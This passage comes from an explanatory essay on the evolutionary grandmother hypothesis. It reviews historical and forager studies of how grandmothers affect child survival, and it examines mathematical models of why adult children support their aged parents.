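The 2004 study found that sons and daughters benefited about equally from a living mother, but larger Finnish samples have not supported this. Chapman, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2021), in *Offspring fertility and grandchild survival enhanced by maternal grandmothers*, attribute both benefits to mothers' mothers. Chapman and Lummaa (2024), in *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition*, studied 27,204 children aged two to five, from families between 1761 and 1980. They concentrated on maternal grandmothers because only they had shown a benefit before, and a repeat of the analysis with paternal grandmothers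 again found none. Grandmothers may have helped partly by nursing the sick. *Grandmother presence improved grandchild survival against childhood infections but not vaccination coverage* reports that historical Finnish children whose grandmothers were present were more likely to survive infections, but no more likely to be vaccinated.

### Healthy families and rich families

Parish records show whether a grandmother was alive, but not whether she helped. Families with living grandmothers may also differ from other families in ways that keep children alive, a problem called confounding. A long-lived woman may have passed on genes for good health, or her family may have been rich enough to feed both old and young. A disaster can also kill several relatives at once. *Who keeps children alive?*, a 2008 review by Sear and Mace, mentions a Dutch town where children's risk of death rose after they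 lost their father, but only for a month. The loss of his wages would presumably have endangered them for longer, so the same illness had probably struck both father and child.

Distance helps separate these explanations. A mother who lives far away shares just as many genes with her daughter as one who lives next door, but she can't mind the children. In the 2004 Finnish data, people who lived in their mother's village had more children than those who lived over 20 kilometres from her. Sacha Engelhardt, Patrick Bergeron and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in 2019 with the parish records of French settlers in Quebec, where travelling hundreds of kilometres was very difficult. Daughters had about 2.1 more children if their mother was alive. Science News Explores' *Grandmother can be good for grandkids* reports that daughters had 0.5 fewer children for every 100 kilometres between them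 and their mothers. Beyond 350 kilometres, a grandmother no longer affected how many grandchildren she had or how many survived.

Engelhardt's group also compared sisters, which removes most differences between families in genes and wealth. Daughters who began having children while their mother was alive had more children than their younger sisters did, and more of those children reached 15. The settlers were mostly French and mostly farmers, according to WHYY's *Living near your grandmother has evolutionary benefits*, so their wealth probably varied less than usual anyway.

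Both comparisons could be misleading. An older sister might marry earlier or get a better share of the family's property, and either alone could give her more children. Daughters who settle 300 kilometres away may also differ from those who stay, perhaps by having less land or getting on badly with their mothers. But the same hidden difference would have to produce both results, and it is hard to think of one that would.

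Grandfathers provide another way to check whether good genes or wealth explain the results. A grandfather is as closely related to his grandchildren as a grandmother is (if he really is their grandfather), and he usually shares her house and income, so living grandfathers should appear to help as much if either explanation is right. Lahdenperä, Russell and Lummaa (2007), in *Selection for long lifespan in men*, found that having a living father made no difference to how many children Finns raised. The age pattern also suggests that wealth isn't the explanation, because a family's wealth should protect a baby at least as well as a three-year-old.

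The evidence closest to an experiment comes from modern policy. *Do grandparents compete with or support their grandchildren?* describes research on South Africa's old-age pension after apartheid, which found that children were better nourished when a grandmother in their household received the extra money, but not when a grandfather did. In Senegal, researchers taught a group of grandmothers about health in pregnancy, and their daughters and daughters-in-law were more likely to follow the advice than women in a comparison group. Neither study measured survival, and cash is a poor substitute for foraged food such as tubers, but both show grandmothers passing on a benefit that came from outside the family.

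### The Gambia and 45 populations

From 1950 to 1974, the physician Ian McGregor had village recorders write down every birth and death in four farming villages in the Gambia. Sear, Steele and colleagues (*The effects of kin on child mortality in rural Gambia*, 2002) used these records to follow 2,294 children up to age five. They stopped at 1974 because a permanent clinic then opened and child deaths fell sharply. Their statistical model accounted for how siblings tend to share the same risks.

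Children were more likely to survive if they had a living mother, maternal grandmother or elder sister. A living father, paternal grandmother, grandfather or elder brother made no difference. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that having a living maternal grandmother doubled a child's chances of survival, which presumably means that about half as many died, as in the Gambian figures that Pang used. The effect appeared mainly around weaning, when a child is first exposed to the germs in ordinary food and often loses its mother's attention to a new baby.

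The lack of data on wealth is a real gap in the records. Still, Gambian wives eventually moved to their husband's compound, so the grandmother who shared the child's household and its income was usually the father's mother, and her survival made no difference. The mother's mother typically lived in the same village or a nearby one. *Maternal grandmothers improve the nutritional status and survival of children* (2000), a companion study, found that young children were taller when their maternal grandmother had stopped having babies than when she was still having them. This fits Hawkes's account, which requires that a woman still raising infants has less to give her grandchildren.

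Sear and Mace's review covers 45 populations, mostly without modern medicine or contraception. The table shows how often having a living relative was associated with better child survival.

| Relative | Populations where the relative improved survival |
|---|---|
| Mother | 28 of 28 |
| Older siblings | 5 of 6 |
| Maternal grandmother | 9 of 13 |
| Paternal grandmother | 9 of 17 |
| Father | 7 of 22 |
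| Paternal grandfather | 3 of 12 |
| Maternal grandfather | 2 of 12 |

In all 12 studies that looked at both grandmothers, at least one of them helped. Sear and Mace counted results instead of averaging the effects because the studies used such different methods, so a small benefit in one village counts as much as a large one in another. Some of the populations overlap, and researchers who found nothing may have been less likely to publish. But few studies found that grandfathers helped, which again makes it difficult to attribute the grandmothers' results to some families being healthier than others.

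The review also shows that grandmothers are easier to replace than mothers. In nineteenth-century Sweden, only 1.6 percent of children whose mothers died giving birth to them lived to the age of five. Yet five of the studies found that a mother's death no longer affected a child's survival after the age of two. Two-year-olds can't feed themselves, so someone else must have cared for them. Older siblings are strong candidates, although the evidence on them comes from only six studies. Their help would reduce the advantage of having a grandmother.

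### Grandmothers whose presence went with more deaths

Two of the 17 studies of paternal grandmothers found that children did worse when the grandmother was alive. One of the best-known cases is Krummhörn, a farming district on the German North Sea coast, where Eckart Voland and Jan Beise analysed church records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Infant deaths were less common when the maternal grandmother was alive and more common when the paternal grandmother was. Voland and Beise also studied stillbirths there, in *The husband's mother is the devil in the house*. Sear and Mace suggest that harassment by a mother-in-law could harm a pregnant woman, and so her baby. In several populations, the paternal grandmother had her largest effect in the first month or year of life, when a child's survival depends heavily on its mother's condition in pregnancy.

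The anthropologist Beverly Strassmann found that among the Dogon, a farming people in Mali, children were more likely to die when their father's mother lived with the family. Dogon couples live with the husband's relatives, so this grandmother eats from the same stores as the children. Maternal grandmothers didn't help either. Girls grew faster when their mother's mother was absent, and Strassmann thinks this was probably because grandmothers made them do hard work such as weeding.

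The rule that mothers' mothers help and fathers' mothers compete has exceptions. *Kin and Child Survival in Rural Malawi* (2008) concerns farmers among whom women live close to their own mothers and sisters, which should make it easy for maternal grandmothers to help. Yet child mortality was higher when maternal grandmothers were present, and the increase was greater for girls and in households where women owned the land. *Kin and child survival in Malawi* (2008), which reports the same research, suggests that the mother's relatives may have been competing for resources, and reports weak evidence that paternal grandmothers helped. Sear and Mace add that the data left out children whose mothers had died, the group for whom maternal grandmothers reportedly did most.

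Where a grandmother lives and whose food she eats might explain most of these differences. A grandmother who lives nearby but has her own food can help without taking much, whereas one who depends on the same fields and cooking pot as the child can help but also compete with the child for food. In Malawi the mother's mother is more likely to share the child's food, and among the Dogon the father's mother is. Page and colleagues cite evidence from pre-industrial Finland that young infants did best when a grandmother was alive but lived in another house. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and nobody has tested it across many populations.

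The difference between the two sides may have other causes. Men have children later than women, so a father's mother tends to be older and frailer. She also can't be as sure that the child is her grandchild. The two grandmothers may also do different work. In rural Ethiopia, Mhairi Gibson and Ruth Mace recorded how relatives spent their time, and found that mothers' mothers took over heavy housework, while fathers' mothers more often worked in the fields and may have received a share of the harvest.

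### The Ache calculation

Farmers store grain and inherit land, while foragers do not, so the grandmothers of Finland and the Gambia may be a poor guide to the past. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado made the first serious calculation for foragers in 1991, using their records of the Ache. They compared what an older woman could gain by helping her children and grandchildren with what she would lose by having no more babies, and found that the gain was smaller than the loss. In 1996 they reported that the presence of grandparents had no effect on whether Ache children died.

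One reason is that few Ache women lived with their mothers. Hill and Hurtado found that only about 10 percent of Ache and Hiwi women in their thirties did, because so many older women had died and families moved so often. Suppose that a woman has nine grandchildren through her daughters, that three of them would die in childhood without her, and that living with them halves the risk. If all nine lived with her, she would save 1.5 of them on average. If only a tenth of her daughters' families did, she would save 0.15, which is genetically equivalent to less than a tenth of a child of her own.

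The 1991 result is evidence against grandmothers' help as a cause of menopause, and later models have mostly supported that result. The 1996 result is stronger evidence against the hypothesis about long life, which requires at least some benefit to grandchildren. But Sear and Mace caution that few forager studies are large enough to measure what affects rare events such as deaths. The Ache records could easily be too few to show an effect as small as the one in Finland.

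### Watching Agta grandmothers

Page and colleagues took a more direct approach. In 2014 they watched who looked after 78 Agta children under six in ten camps. They observed each child for nine hours and recorded every 20 seconds what the child was doing and who within three metres was caring for it. The children had 29 living grandmothers.

Maternal grandmothers gave only 3 percent of the care infants received and 1.9 percent of the care toddlers received. Paternal grandmothers gave 0.3 percent at both ages. Many of the grandmothers were dead or lived elsewhere. Just over half the children had a living maternal grandmother, a third lived in the same camp as her, and 28 percent received any care from her. She probably gave closer to a tenth of the care that this last group received, including demanding work such as feeding and washing.

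The researchers used averages to work out when a grandmother is free to help. Agta women have their last baby at about 41, and children need a lot of care until about 11, which keeps their mother busy until 52. In neighbouring Agta groups, a woman of 45 could expect to live to 59. That leaves about seven years in which she can help. The table shows what grandmothers did before, during and after those years.

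| Grandmother's age | Number of women | Her own children aged 16 or under | Her grandchildren aged 16 or under | Share of observations in which she cared for a given grandchild | Total times seen caring for grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 14 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.7% | 338 |
| 52 to 59 | 9 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 9.2% | 298 |
| 60 and over | 6 | 0 | 15.8 | 0.2% | 11 |

Judging by the last column, the seven-year window seems too narrow. Grandmothers who still had children at home gave slightly more care in total than those who didn't. They also had fewer grandchildren to divide it among, so each grandchild got about twice as much. Page and colleagues estimate that each additional child a woman had aged 11 or under reduced her care for any one grandchild by about 21 percent, but the uncertainty range included no reduction. The evidence that grandchildren compete with each other for care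 was stronger. Each additional grandchild under two was associated with about a third less care for each grandchild.

Agta grandmothers stopped helping when they became frail. Women over 60 had the most grandchildren and no dependent children of their own, but observers recorded them giving their grandchildren almost no help. Only six women were this old, and one of them gave most of the care recorded for the six, so the exact figure means little. Still, a fall from about 300 to 11 is too large to dismiss.

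The Agta study measured childcare, not food. An old woman who spent the morning gathering food for her grandchildren, out of their sight, would have scored zero. Hawkes thinks help with food lengthened human life, and Kaplan's group estimates that people keep producing a surplus until about 70. So the study shows that old Agta women are not babysitters, which limits how they can help, but it only partly tests the grandmother hypothesis. It also didn't examine whether children who received more care were more likely to survive.

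Grandmothers do more in other forager groups. Among the BaYaka of the Congo, they give about four times as much direct care as Agta grandmothers do. Page and colleagues attribute this to BaYaka women having fewer children, both overall and late in life, so a grandmother is less often busy with her own children and has fewer grandchildren to divide her time among. Across hunter-gatherers, grandmothers provide from 2 to 21 percent of the childcare given by people other than the mother, a wider range than for any other kind of helper.

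Even at the top of that range, other people provide most of the care. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports that people who were not having children themselves accounted for about 70 percent of the time that children spent near potential helpers, but grandmothers and other older women contributed only modestly. Much of the rest came from other children. A grandmother's help could still matter out of proportion to her hours if it comes when a child is sick or newly weaned. The Finnish results suggest this kind of help, since the benefit appeared at particular ages.

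### Why a benefit is not yet a cause

Even if grandmothers everywhere saved some of their grandchildren, this would not show that people live long because of it. The simplest reason, given by Sear and Mace, is that a woman who can no longer have children can best pass on her genes by helping the descendants she has. If long life had evolved because of men's hunting or as a by-product of safer conditions, we would still expect old women to help their grandchildren. Hawkes's hypothesis requires this benefit, but most of its rivals also allow it, so finding it does little to help us choose between them.

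The benefit of grandmothers' help must also have been large enough to offset the upkeep of a more durable body, and must have existed under the conditions in which long life evolved, perhaps more than a million years ago. Eighteenth-century Finnish women lived under different conditions, with cows, stoves and parish relief that *Homo erectus* did not have.

Lahdenperä and colleagues offer one piece of evidence linking the benefit to lifespan. In both populations they studied, women's death rates began to climb steeply at about the time their children stopped having children. Women who survived to 50 died on average at 68 in Finland and 74 in Canada, close to the age in each country when living longer would bring little further benefit. But the Canadians, from Saguenay, descended mostly from French settlers who had arrived only a couple of centuries earlier, and a six-year difference is far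 too large to have evolved in that time. Food, disease and work must explain most of it. If the match between lifespan and benefit depends partly on living conditions, it can't be strong evidence about selection.

Better evidence would come from populations where the benefit ends at different ages. Chapman and colleagues observe that death rates rise with age in a similar way across societies without modern medicine, although the timing of births and the usefulness of grandmothers vary a good deal between them. This is compatible with selection in a shared past. It also means the rise in deaths doesn't follow how useful grandmothers are in each society, so a close match in one society could be a coincidence.

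### Age, lineage and residence

The age pattern is the most consistent part of the evidence. Grandmothers help most from their forties to their sixties, help less as they near 70, and may do harm after 75. Selection through grandchildren could therefore have favoured strength at 60 much more than survival to 85. Human bodies age in roughly this way, although frailty would make an old woman less useful whatever its cause.

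In most populations, the reliable helper is the mother's mother. This is a difficulty for the combined explanation, in which grandmothers' help lengthened life and competition between generations kept the fertile years short. Johnstone and Cant's theory of competition works best if women left home at marriage, in which case the older women in a group would have lived mainly with their sons' children. If ancestral women moved far, as female chimpanzees usually do, their mothers would have been too far away to help. The two ideas fit together only if women left home but stayed nearby, as in the Gambian villages and the Finnish parishes. That may well have been common, but there is no direct evidence of it for early humans.

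Grandmothers most needed feeding and nursing when they were over 75 or close to death, and in Finland they typically lived with their sons at that stage. Their presence was associated with more deaths among their sons' infants. On these figures, a son who looked after his mother at that age gave up some of his own reproductive success, and any return on that care must have come from what she had done earlier or from something other than her grandchildren's survival.

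## Care for parents as a return on their help

A frail grandmother in a Finnish farmhouse may have taken more from her son's family than she gave it. Chu and Lee (2013) and Garay and colleagues (2018) nevertheless built mathematical models in which natural selection favours feeding an old mother. In both models, she has to use the food to help her grandchildren, and her help has to be worth more to the giver than the food.

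In both models, a daughter gains from caring for her mother only through the help that her mother can still give. Help that her mother gave 30 years ago can't add to the daughter's future reproduction, so neither model gives any weight to gratitude.

### The cost comes first

A young woman who shares food with her mother immediately reduces her own reproduction, so a mutation that causes this sharing would normally fail to spread. Her children may feed her one day, but only about half of them will inherit the mutation, and by then the food can't help her have more children.

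Chu and Lee's solution is a division of labour between younger and older women that develops in three stages. First, the women share out foraging and childcare according to who is better at each. Then the older women stop having babies. Finally, the younger women feed the older ones.

### Sharing the work

In Chu and Lee's model, a woman lives for up to three periods, as a child, a young adult and an old adult. Adults divide their time between foraging and childcare. All the children share equally in the food and care that adults provide, and a child's chance of survival depends on how much of each it gets. Mothers need some time for nursing, but otherwise an hour of a grandmother's care counts for as much as an hour of a mother's.

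The older woman's energy budget is

E₂ + c₂ × m₂ + T₂ = ε₂ × (1 − t₂)

The right-hand side is the food she collects, where ε₂ is what she would bring in if she foraged all the time and t₂ is the share of her time she spends on childcare. The left-hand side is how she uses the food. She needs E₂ to stay alive and fit to work, has m₂ babies that take c₂ of energy each, and gives T₂ to the children. A younger woman has the same budget, with subscript 1 instead of 2, plus the energy she spends on surviving into old age.

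In an invented example, a young woman gathers 800 kilocalories an hour and her mother gathers 500. If the daughter takes over an hour of her mother's foraging and the mother takes over an hour of the daughter's childcare, the children get just as much care and the group has 300 more kilocalories.

Selection can't arrange this swap directly, because a mutation changes only the behaviour of those who carry it. The mutation in the model makes a woman forage slightly more when she is young and mind children slightly more when she is old. The first young woman to carry it has a mother who doesn't cooperate. But earlier selection has already brought her use of time close to the best available, so she loses almost nothing by changing it slightly. When she is old, about half of her daughters carry the mutation too, and the family benefits from the swap.

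This argument doesn't work for gifts of food to a mother. Such a gift shrinks the daughter's budget rather than dividing it differently, so she loses from the start.

### Menopause first

In the second stage, the older woman has fewer babies, needs less food for them, and spends the time she saves on her grandchildren. The younger woman can then forage more and have more babies or feed them better. The group as a whole gains if

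ε₁/c₁ > ε₂/c₂

so an hour of foraging by a young woman has to pay for more births than an hour of foraging by an old one. For the mutation to spread among individuals, extra food must also improve children's survival a good deal. It probably does in a species whose young depend on adults for many years.

However, the calculation for individuals has a gap. Chu and Lee require that more of the older woman's own late babies survive in total, even though she has fewer of them. This can be true when she gives up a few births, but not when she gives up all of them, because then she has no late babies to survive. Fertility can fall to zero in this model only if the calculation also counts the grandchildren she gains.

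This matters less than it might, because the third stage doesn't depend on why fertility ends. If Hawkes is right that women inherited an ape's age at menopause, they could have reached the same starting point without the second stage.

### Food for the grandmother

By the third stage, the older woman has no more babies (m₂ = 0) and no surplus food to give (T₂ = 0). She forages just enough to feed herself and spends the rest of her time on her grandchildren. If her daughters give her an amount of food F, her budget becomes

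E₂ = ε₂ × (1 − t₂) + F

When a daughter gives her mother food, the mother's needs, E₂, don't change, so she can forage less and mind children more. If the mother needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gathers 500 an hour, she has to forage for four hours. If her daughter gives her 500 kilocalories, she has to forage for only three. The daughter can gather those 500 kilocalories in 37.5 minutes, and in return she gains an hour of childcare.

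The daughter gains only because she forages faster than her mother. If they gathered food equally fast, she would have to forage for an hour to free an hour of her mother's time. The slower the mother forages, the more the daughter gains. If the mother could gather only 200 kilocalories an hour, the daughter could free an hour of her mother's time with 15 minutes of foraging. So the daughter gains most from feeding a mother who is too weak to dig but still alert enough to watch a toddler. Once the mother can't watch a toddler either, the daughter gains nothing by feeding her.

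In this model, there is also a limit to how much food is worth giving the mother. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, she has stopped foraging altogether, and any further food is wasted. The model doesn't cover nursing her, or carrying her when the camp moves.

The mother must also have no other use for the time she saves, which is why Chu and Lee argue that menopause had to come first. A mother who was still fertile could use the food to have another baby. Chu and Lee assume that births take more energy at older ages, so the daughter could have had more babies by keeping the food herself. Her mother's baby would be no more closely related to her than a child of her own, and only half as closely related if it had a different father from hers, which would make the gift even worse.

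"No other use" is a stricter condition than the arithmetic requires. In the example, the daughter comes out ahead as long as more than 62.5 percent of the time she frees for her mother goes to the grandchildren (500 divided by 800), so her mother could spend a third of it on other things. But a fertile mother with a new baby would probably spend much more than a third of it on the baby, so the order of events still makes sense.

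A daughter who feeds her mother gains through her own children, so her relatedness to her mother doesn't enter this calculation. A daughter-in-law would gain just as much from feeding the same old woman. Relatedness matters for the grandmother, because it gives her an evolutionary reason to spend her free time on these children instead of someone else's.

### Sisters who don't give

Chu and Lee assume that an older woman sets up a household with all her surviving children, and that her grown daughters raise their babies there. They also assume that men contribute genes but neither hunt nor look after children, which leaves out most of what Kaplan's group thinks made human families work. When the mutation is new, only about half of the daughters carry it, so some sisters feed their mother while others benefit from the childcare without feeding her.

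To deal with these sisters, Chu and Lee explicitly assume that a family does at least as well as before when the grandmother and half or more of her daughters follow the new pattern. A family with six daughters must therefore do at least as well when only three of them feed their mother. Chu and Lee consider this reasonable, but they are assuming a large part of what a theory of care for parents has to explain, which is whether the givers still gain when their sisters don't give.

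It is easier to satisfy in their model than it might be in life, because mothers also put their own childcare into the common pool. Suppose instead that each mother minds only her own children, while the grandmother divides her time equally among all her grandchildren. With four sisters who have equal numbers of children, an hour of her time gives the daughter who fed her 15 minutes of care for her own children and 45 minutes for her nieces and nephews. Nieces and nephews are half as closely related to her, so their 45 minutes are worth 22.5 to her. The total is 37.5 minutes, exactly what the food took to gather. With a fifth sister she would lose. (A grandmother can watch several children at once, which the model ignores and which would make larger families workable.)

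Chu and Lee recognise that in a large group of more distant relatives, other people's children take most of the benefit, and a further mutation for accepting the childcare without feeding anyone could spread. They conjecture that small groups of close relatives were most likely to develop care for parents. This conjecture does not fit easily with Lee's simulations of food sharing, in which groups averaging 15 members usually outlasted small families.

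### Grandmothers who gather

A more serious difficulty is that the third stage, unlike the first two, works only if older women specialise in childcare, and older forager women often specialise in foraging instead. The Hadza grandmothers Hawkes studied dug tubers while their daughters nursed. Gurven and Kaplan reported in 2006 that younger women tend to stay in camp with their children while older women go out to forage.

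Chu and Lee reply that the statistical curve in that study could only fall with age, so it couldn't have shown a late rise in childcare even if there was one. They also cite descriptions of very old people looking after children. Hill and Hurtado wrote that when Ache grandmothers become too old for heavy work, they babysit so that their daughters and daughters-in-law can work without children to mind. Ache grandfathers do the same, which lets younger adults forage far from camp, sometimes overnight. Biesele and Howell gave a similar account of the !Kung.

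So an older woman may go through two phases, gathering food for her family while she is strong and minding children when she is weak. Chu and Lee admit that modeling this would require three adult age groups, and their model has only two. The two-phase version is more believable than the original, but it moves the whole exchange into the last years of life, when the evidence that grandparents are useful is weakest. Hill and Hurtado themselves found that the presence of grandparents made no difference to whether Ache children died.

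Food transfers at least change direction at about the right age. Hooper and colleagues recorded food production and sharing among 1,254 Tsimane in eight communities, interviewing families about twice a week for an average of 14 months. Mothers in their thirties gave their children a net 1,042 kilocalories a day. Mothers in their late sixties and seventies received a net 474 kilocalories a day from their adult children, while still giving about 50 to their grandchildren. The reversal was statistically clear only for mothers in their seventies, and fathers showed no clear reversal.

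Counting only food, these old women returned about a tenth of what they received. In Chu and Lee's theory, the return is childcare, which the Tsimane study didn't measure. At 729 kilocalories an hour, the average for hunter-gatherers given earlier, a younger adult could gather 474 kilocalories in about 39 minutes. An old woman who took over 39 minutes of a younger adult's childcare a day would have made up for those 474 kilocalories.

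In Page and colleagues' Agta data, converted into time, grandmothers aged 52 to 59 gave their grandchildren an average of about 100 minutes of care in a nine-hour day, counting each child separately. Those aged 60 and over gave less than four minutes. The older group was very small, and the Agta and the Tsimane live differently. But on these numbers, women old enough to need the food give almost no childcare in return, and only the younger women, who don't yet need it, could easily repay it.

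Some Tsimane food also passes from children to parents for reasons unrelated to grandmothers. Sons in their early twenties gave their parents a net 278 kilocalories a day, and Hooper and colleagues estimate that older parents who still have many dependants receive food from their grown children. This food helps feed younger siblings. Menopause therefore can't be necessary for every transfer from children to parents, and the claim that menopause came first should apply only to adults with children of their own who support an old mother.

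Children-in-law gave Tsimane mothers-in-law a net 206 kilocalories a day, averaged over all ages. Most of these children-in-law weren't blood relatives of the women they fed. We would expect this if people feed an old woman for the sake of their own children, but also if spouses simply help each other's parents.

### Food that keeps a grandparent alive

Garay and colleagues start from the Fifth Commandment, to honour one's father and mother, and ask whether a biological version of it could spread by natural selection. Their "Fifth Rule" is that people of reproductive age should give some of their resources to parents past reproductive age. In the model, children inherit this behaviour from their parents. The model doesn't distinguish between inheritance through genes and through upbringing, because early human populations were so sparse that families would seldom have copied one another.

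The model represents a family with a Leslie matrix, a table that lists the births and the chance of survival at each age. Multiplying the number of people at each age by this matrix gives the numbers one time step later. After many steps, the family grows at a constant rate, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which the model uses as its measure of fitness. Families that grow faster replace the others.

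The smallest useful version has only children and parents:

| | From each child | From each parent |
|---|---|---|
| Children at the next step | 0 | α |
| Parents at the next step | ω₁ | 0 |

Here α is the number of offspring per parent and ω₁ is the chance that a child survives to become a parent. The growth rate is the square root of α × ω₁. One numerical example in the study uses α = 6 and ω₁ = 0.45, which gives √2.7, or 1.64 per step. No population could grow this fast for long, so the full model limits survival when the population gets too large.

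Grandparents aren't in the table. They have no more children, so they affect the family's growth only by changing the numbers for everyone else. If supporting them reduces births by 10 percent, child survival must rise by more than 11 percent, from 0.45 to just over 0.50, for the support to increase the family's growth.

### How useful a grandparent has to be

Garay and colleagues find that care for parents spreads when

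a₂₁ × ω₂ × (b − ω₃) > ω₁

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a₂₁ is how effectively a grandparent's help improves the survival of grandchildren.
- ω₂ is the chance that a parent survives to become a grandparent.
- ω₃ is a grandparent's chance of survival without support.
- b is the most that support from grown children can do for a grandparent's survival.
- ω₁ is the average survival of children.

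The left-hand side is the benefit. Supporting a parent helps a grandchild only if she has lived long enough to be a grandparent, the food keeps her alive when she might have died, and she is of some use. The term b − ω₃ appears because grandparents who would survive anyway don't need feeding.

The right-hand side is the loss of surviving children from having fewer births. In a simplified calculation, suppose a couple give up a small share y of their resources and lose the same share of their births. Each lost birth would have produced ω₁ of a surviving child, so they lose y × ω₁ surviving children per birth they would have had. The survival of their remaining children rises by y × a₂₁ × ω₂ × (b − ω₃). Dividing the gain and the loss by y gives the two sides of the condition above.

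The same numerical example has ω₂ = 0.62 and ω₃ = 0.25. If b is 0.75, the left-hand side is

a₂₁ × 0.62 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.31 × a₂₁

and this is greater than 0.45 only if a₂₁ is above about 1.45. If b is 0.5, it falls to 0.155 × a₂₁, so a₂₁ must be above about 2.9. A grandparent whom food helps half as much has to be twice as useful.

If a₂₁ is zero, the left-hand side is zero whatever the value of b. Selection would not favour feeding an old woman who couldn't help her grandchildren, even if she would die without the food. Garay and colleagues state that the Fifth Rule has no evolutionary advantage without an increase in grandchildren's survival.

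The simplified calculation also gives the best amount to share. The table uses b = 0.75 and six births for a couple who give nothing.

| Usefulness of grandparents (a₂₁) | Best share of resources to give them | Births | Child survival | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 45% | 2.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 45% | 2.70 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.2 | 53.5% | 2.77 |
| 3 | 26% | 4.5 | 69% | 3.07 |

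A grandparent with an a₂₁ of 1 is some help, but not enough to justify any support. Above the threshold, the best share to give rises with the grandparent's usefulness, but it never reaches 100 percent, because a couple who gave everything away would have no children. If a couple gave 26 percent to a grandparent who couldn't help at all, they would have about two surviving children instead of 2.7.

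Garay and colleagues also give a condition for life past fertility to evolve in the first place. With the same symbols, it is

a₂₁ × ω₂ × ω₃ > ω₁

With the values above, a₂₁ has to be more than about 2.9. So if grandparents were useful enough for long life to evolve, they were also useful enough to be worth feeding, provided that b was above 0.5. This is the best argument in either model for connecting the two claims about grandmothers. It also fits Chu and Lee's order of events, in which life past fertility came before care for parents.

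A value of 2.9 is high. It means that help from surviving grandparents could double a child's chance of survival, from 0.45 to 0.90. In the Gambia, where maternal grandmothers had an unusually large effect, their presence roughly halved child deaths. Halving the 55 percent mortality in this example would add about 0.28 to the chance of survival. The Finnish effect on toddlers was far smaller. The comparison is rough, because the parameter values are only illustrations and grandmothers can also increase births, but the known benefits to survival don't seem large enough to meet the condition by themselves.

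The result also depends on how costs and benefits change with the amount given. In their numerical work, Garay and colleagues found that care was less likely to evolve when both were linear, and more likely when benefits were convex and costs concave. If those terms have their usual meaning, large gifts do disproportionately more good than small ones, and each further gift takes less from the giver than the one before. That would make it hard for care to begin, because a family that gave only a little would do worse than one that gave nothing. For food, the opposite seems more likely, since a starving person benefits most from the first bowl.

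Garay and colleagues write in their summary that the rule will spread even if supporting grandmothers "considerably decreases" the parents' own survival and fertility, as long as it radically improves the survival of grandchildren. In their results, they describe a slight decrease for the parents. Both can be true for different parameter values, but the slight decrease is the safer reading because nobody has shown that real grandparents radically improve their grandchildren's survival.

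### Time or years

In Chu and Lee's model, old age has a fixed length, and food gives the grandmother more time for childcare. In the Fifth Rule model, food gives her a better chance of staying alive, and she can help in any way that improves her grandchildren's survival. The Fifth Rule model therefore avoids the problem of grandmothers who gather, and it could also apply to old people who are too weak to gather or look after children. Garay and colleagues think teaching was probably critical. They extend the argument to grandfathers, whose chances of having more children usually fall once their wives reach menopause. They cite research on foragers in the forests of eastern North America, where older men hold detailed knowledge of resources over huge areas. A man could keep such knowledge after he can no longer hunt, but no one has measured how many grandchildren it saved.

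Garay and colleagues' criticism that the earlier model leaves out the trade-off between supporting a mother and having children is only partly fair. Chu and Lee describe the trade-off clearly and argue that the extra childcare outweighs it. But they don't work out how many births the daughter gives up, and they support the third stage with the grandmother's budget and a verbal argument instead of a numerical condition like the one for the Fifth Rule.

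On the other hand, the later model makes cooperation within the family too easy. It compares whole families that do or don't support their old members, so it has no equivalent of the sister who leaves the feeding to others. Each of four siblings would do best if the other three fed their mother, and a model that treats the siblings as a single unit can't show whether any of them would feed her.

### What nobody has measured

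Neither study tests its model against data. To test the models, researchers would need to know whether old people who receive more food live longer or do more for their grandchildren, and whether the people who feed them end up with more surviving children. There is a little evidence that care helps old people live longer. Garay and colleagues cite Biesele and Howell, who observed that !Kung people without a spouse, children or other close relatives to care for them may be unlikely to reach old age. If so, b could be large. But this is an ethnographic observation, not a comparison of death rates, and it doesn't show that the survivors helped anyone.

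Arnot and Mace describe their 2021 study as the first to test the idea with real data. They reasoned that a woman who can still have babies gains more from her parents' help than one who can't, so she should do more for them. They selected 934 women aged 55 or 56 who had at least one living parent and one grandchild from a survey that has followed people born in Britain in one week of 1958. After adjusting for health, work, education and other differences, they found that women who had stopped menstruating spent 35 percent less time helping their parents and 55 percent more time looking after grandchildren than those who hadn't.

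The result is fairly clear for grandchildren but fragile for parents. Before the adjustments, the typical woman who had stopped menstruating helped her parents for two hours a week, compared with one hour for those who hadn't. A statistical model that left out menstruation fitted the data on parents almost as well as one that included it. Only 98 of the women were still menstruating, which is unusual at 55, and they may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed.

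Arnot and Mace also acknowledge that these women were very unlikely to have another baby, and that their parents were in their early eighties on average, an age when grandparents are usually less help with children. So the exchange in the models could hardly have been happening. At most, the women were following a tendency that evolved under other conditions, and the study can't show what those conditions were.

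In both models, care is also a fixed habit that spreads because old parents are useful on average. Neither model includes, for comparison, a daughter who feeds her mother only while her mother can help. By the models' arithmetic, that daughter would save the food that brings no return and leave more surviving children than one who kept giving.

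## Care for parents that does not depend on their help

Several accounts explain why a daughter might go on feeding a mother who is too weak to help. In one, the mother's help is the original cause of care, but the motive persists after the help ends. The others trace care to the bond formed in childhood, to social pressure, or to the example that carers set for their own children. The accounts lead to different predictions about how children will treat a parent who can no longer contribute anything.

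### A motive that outlasts its benefit

The economist Donald Cox asked in 1987 whether people support the elderly out of altruism or in exchange for something. Chu and Lee, who think the motive is altruistic, answer that the swap of food for childcare looks like an exchange only from the point of view of evolution. The daughter wants her mother to eat, the mother wants to look after her grandchildren, and neither keeps track of what the other owes her.

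Researchers could test why a daughter supports her mother. If she does it in exchange for childcare, she should continue for as long as she wants the childcare, but if she simply wants her mother to be fed, she should give less when somebody else provides the food. Chu and Lee think public pensions and nursing have reduced private care in rich countries in this way. They cite the National Transfer Accounts, a project that compares transfers between generations in many countries. In several Asian countries with weak public pensions, the elderly receive more from younger adults in private transfers than they give. In most other countries, people over 65 give their families more than they get, but above 75 they are increasingly likely to be net recipients.

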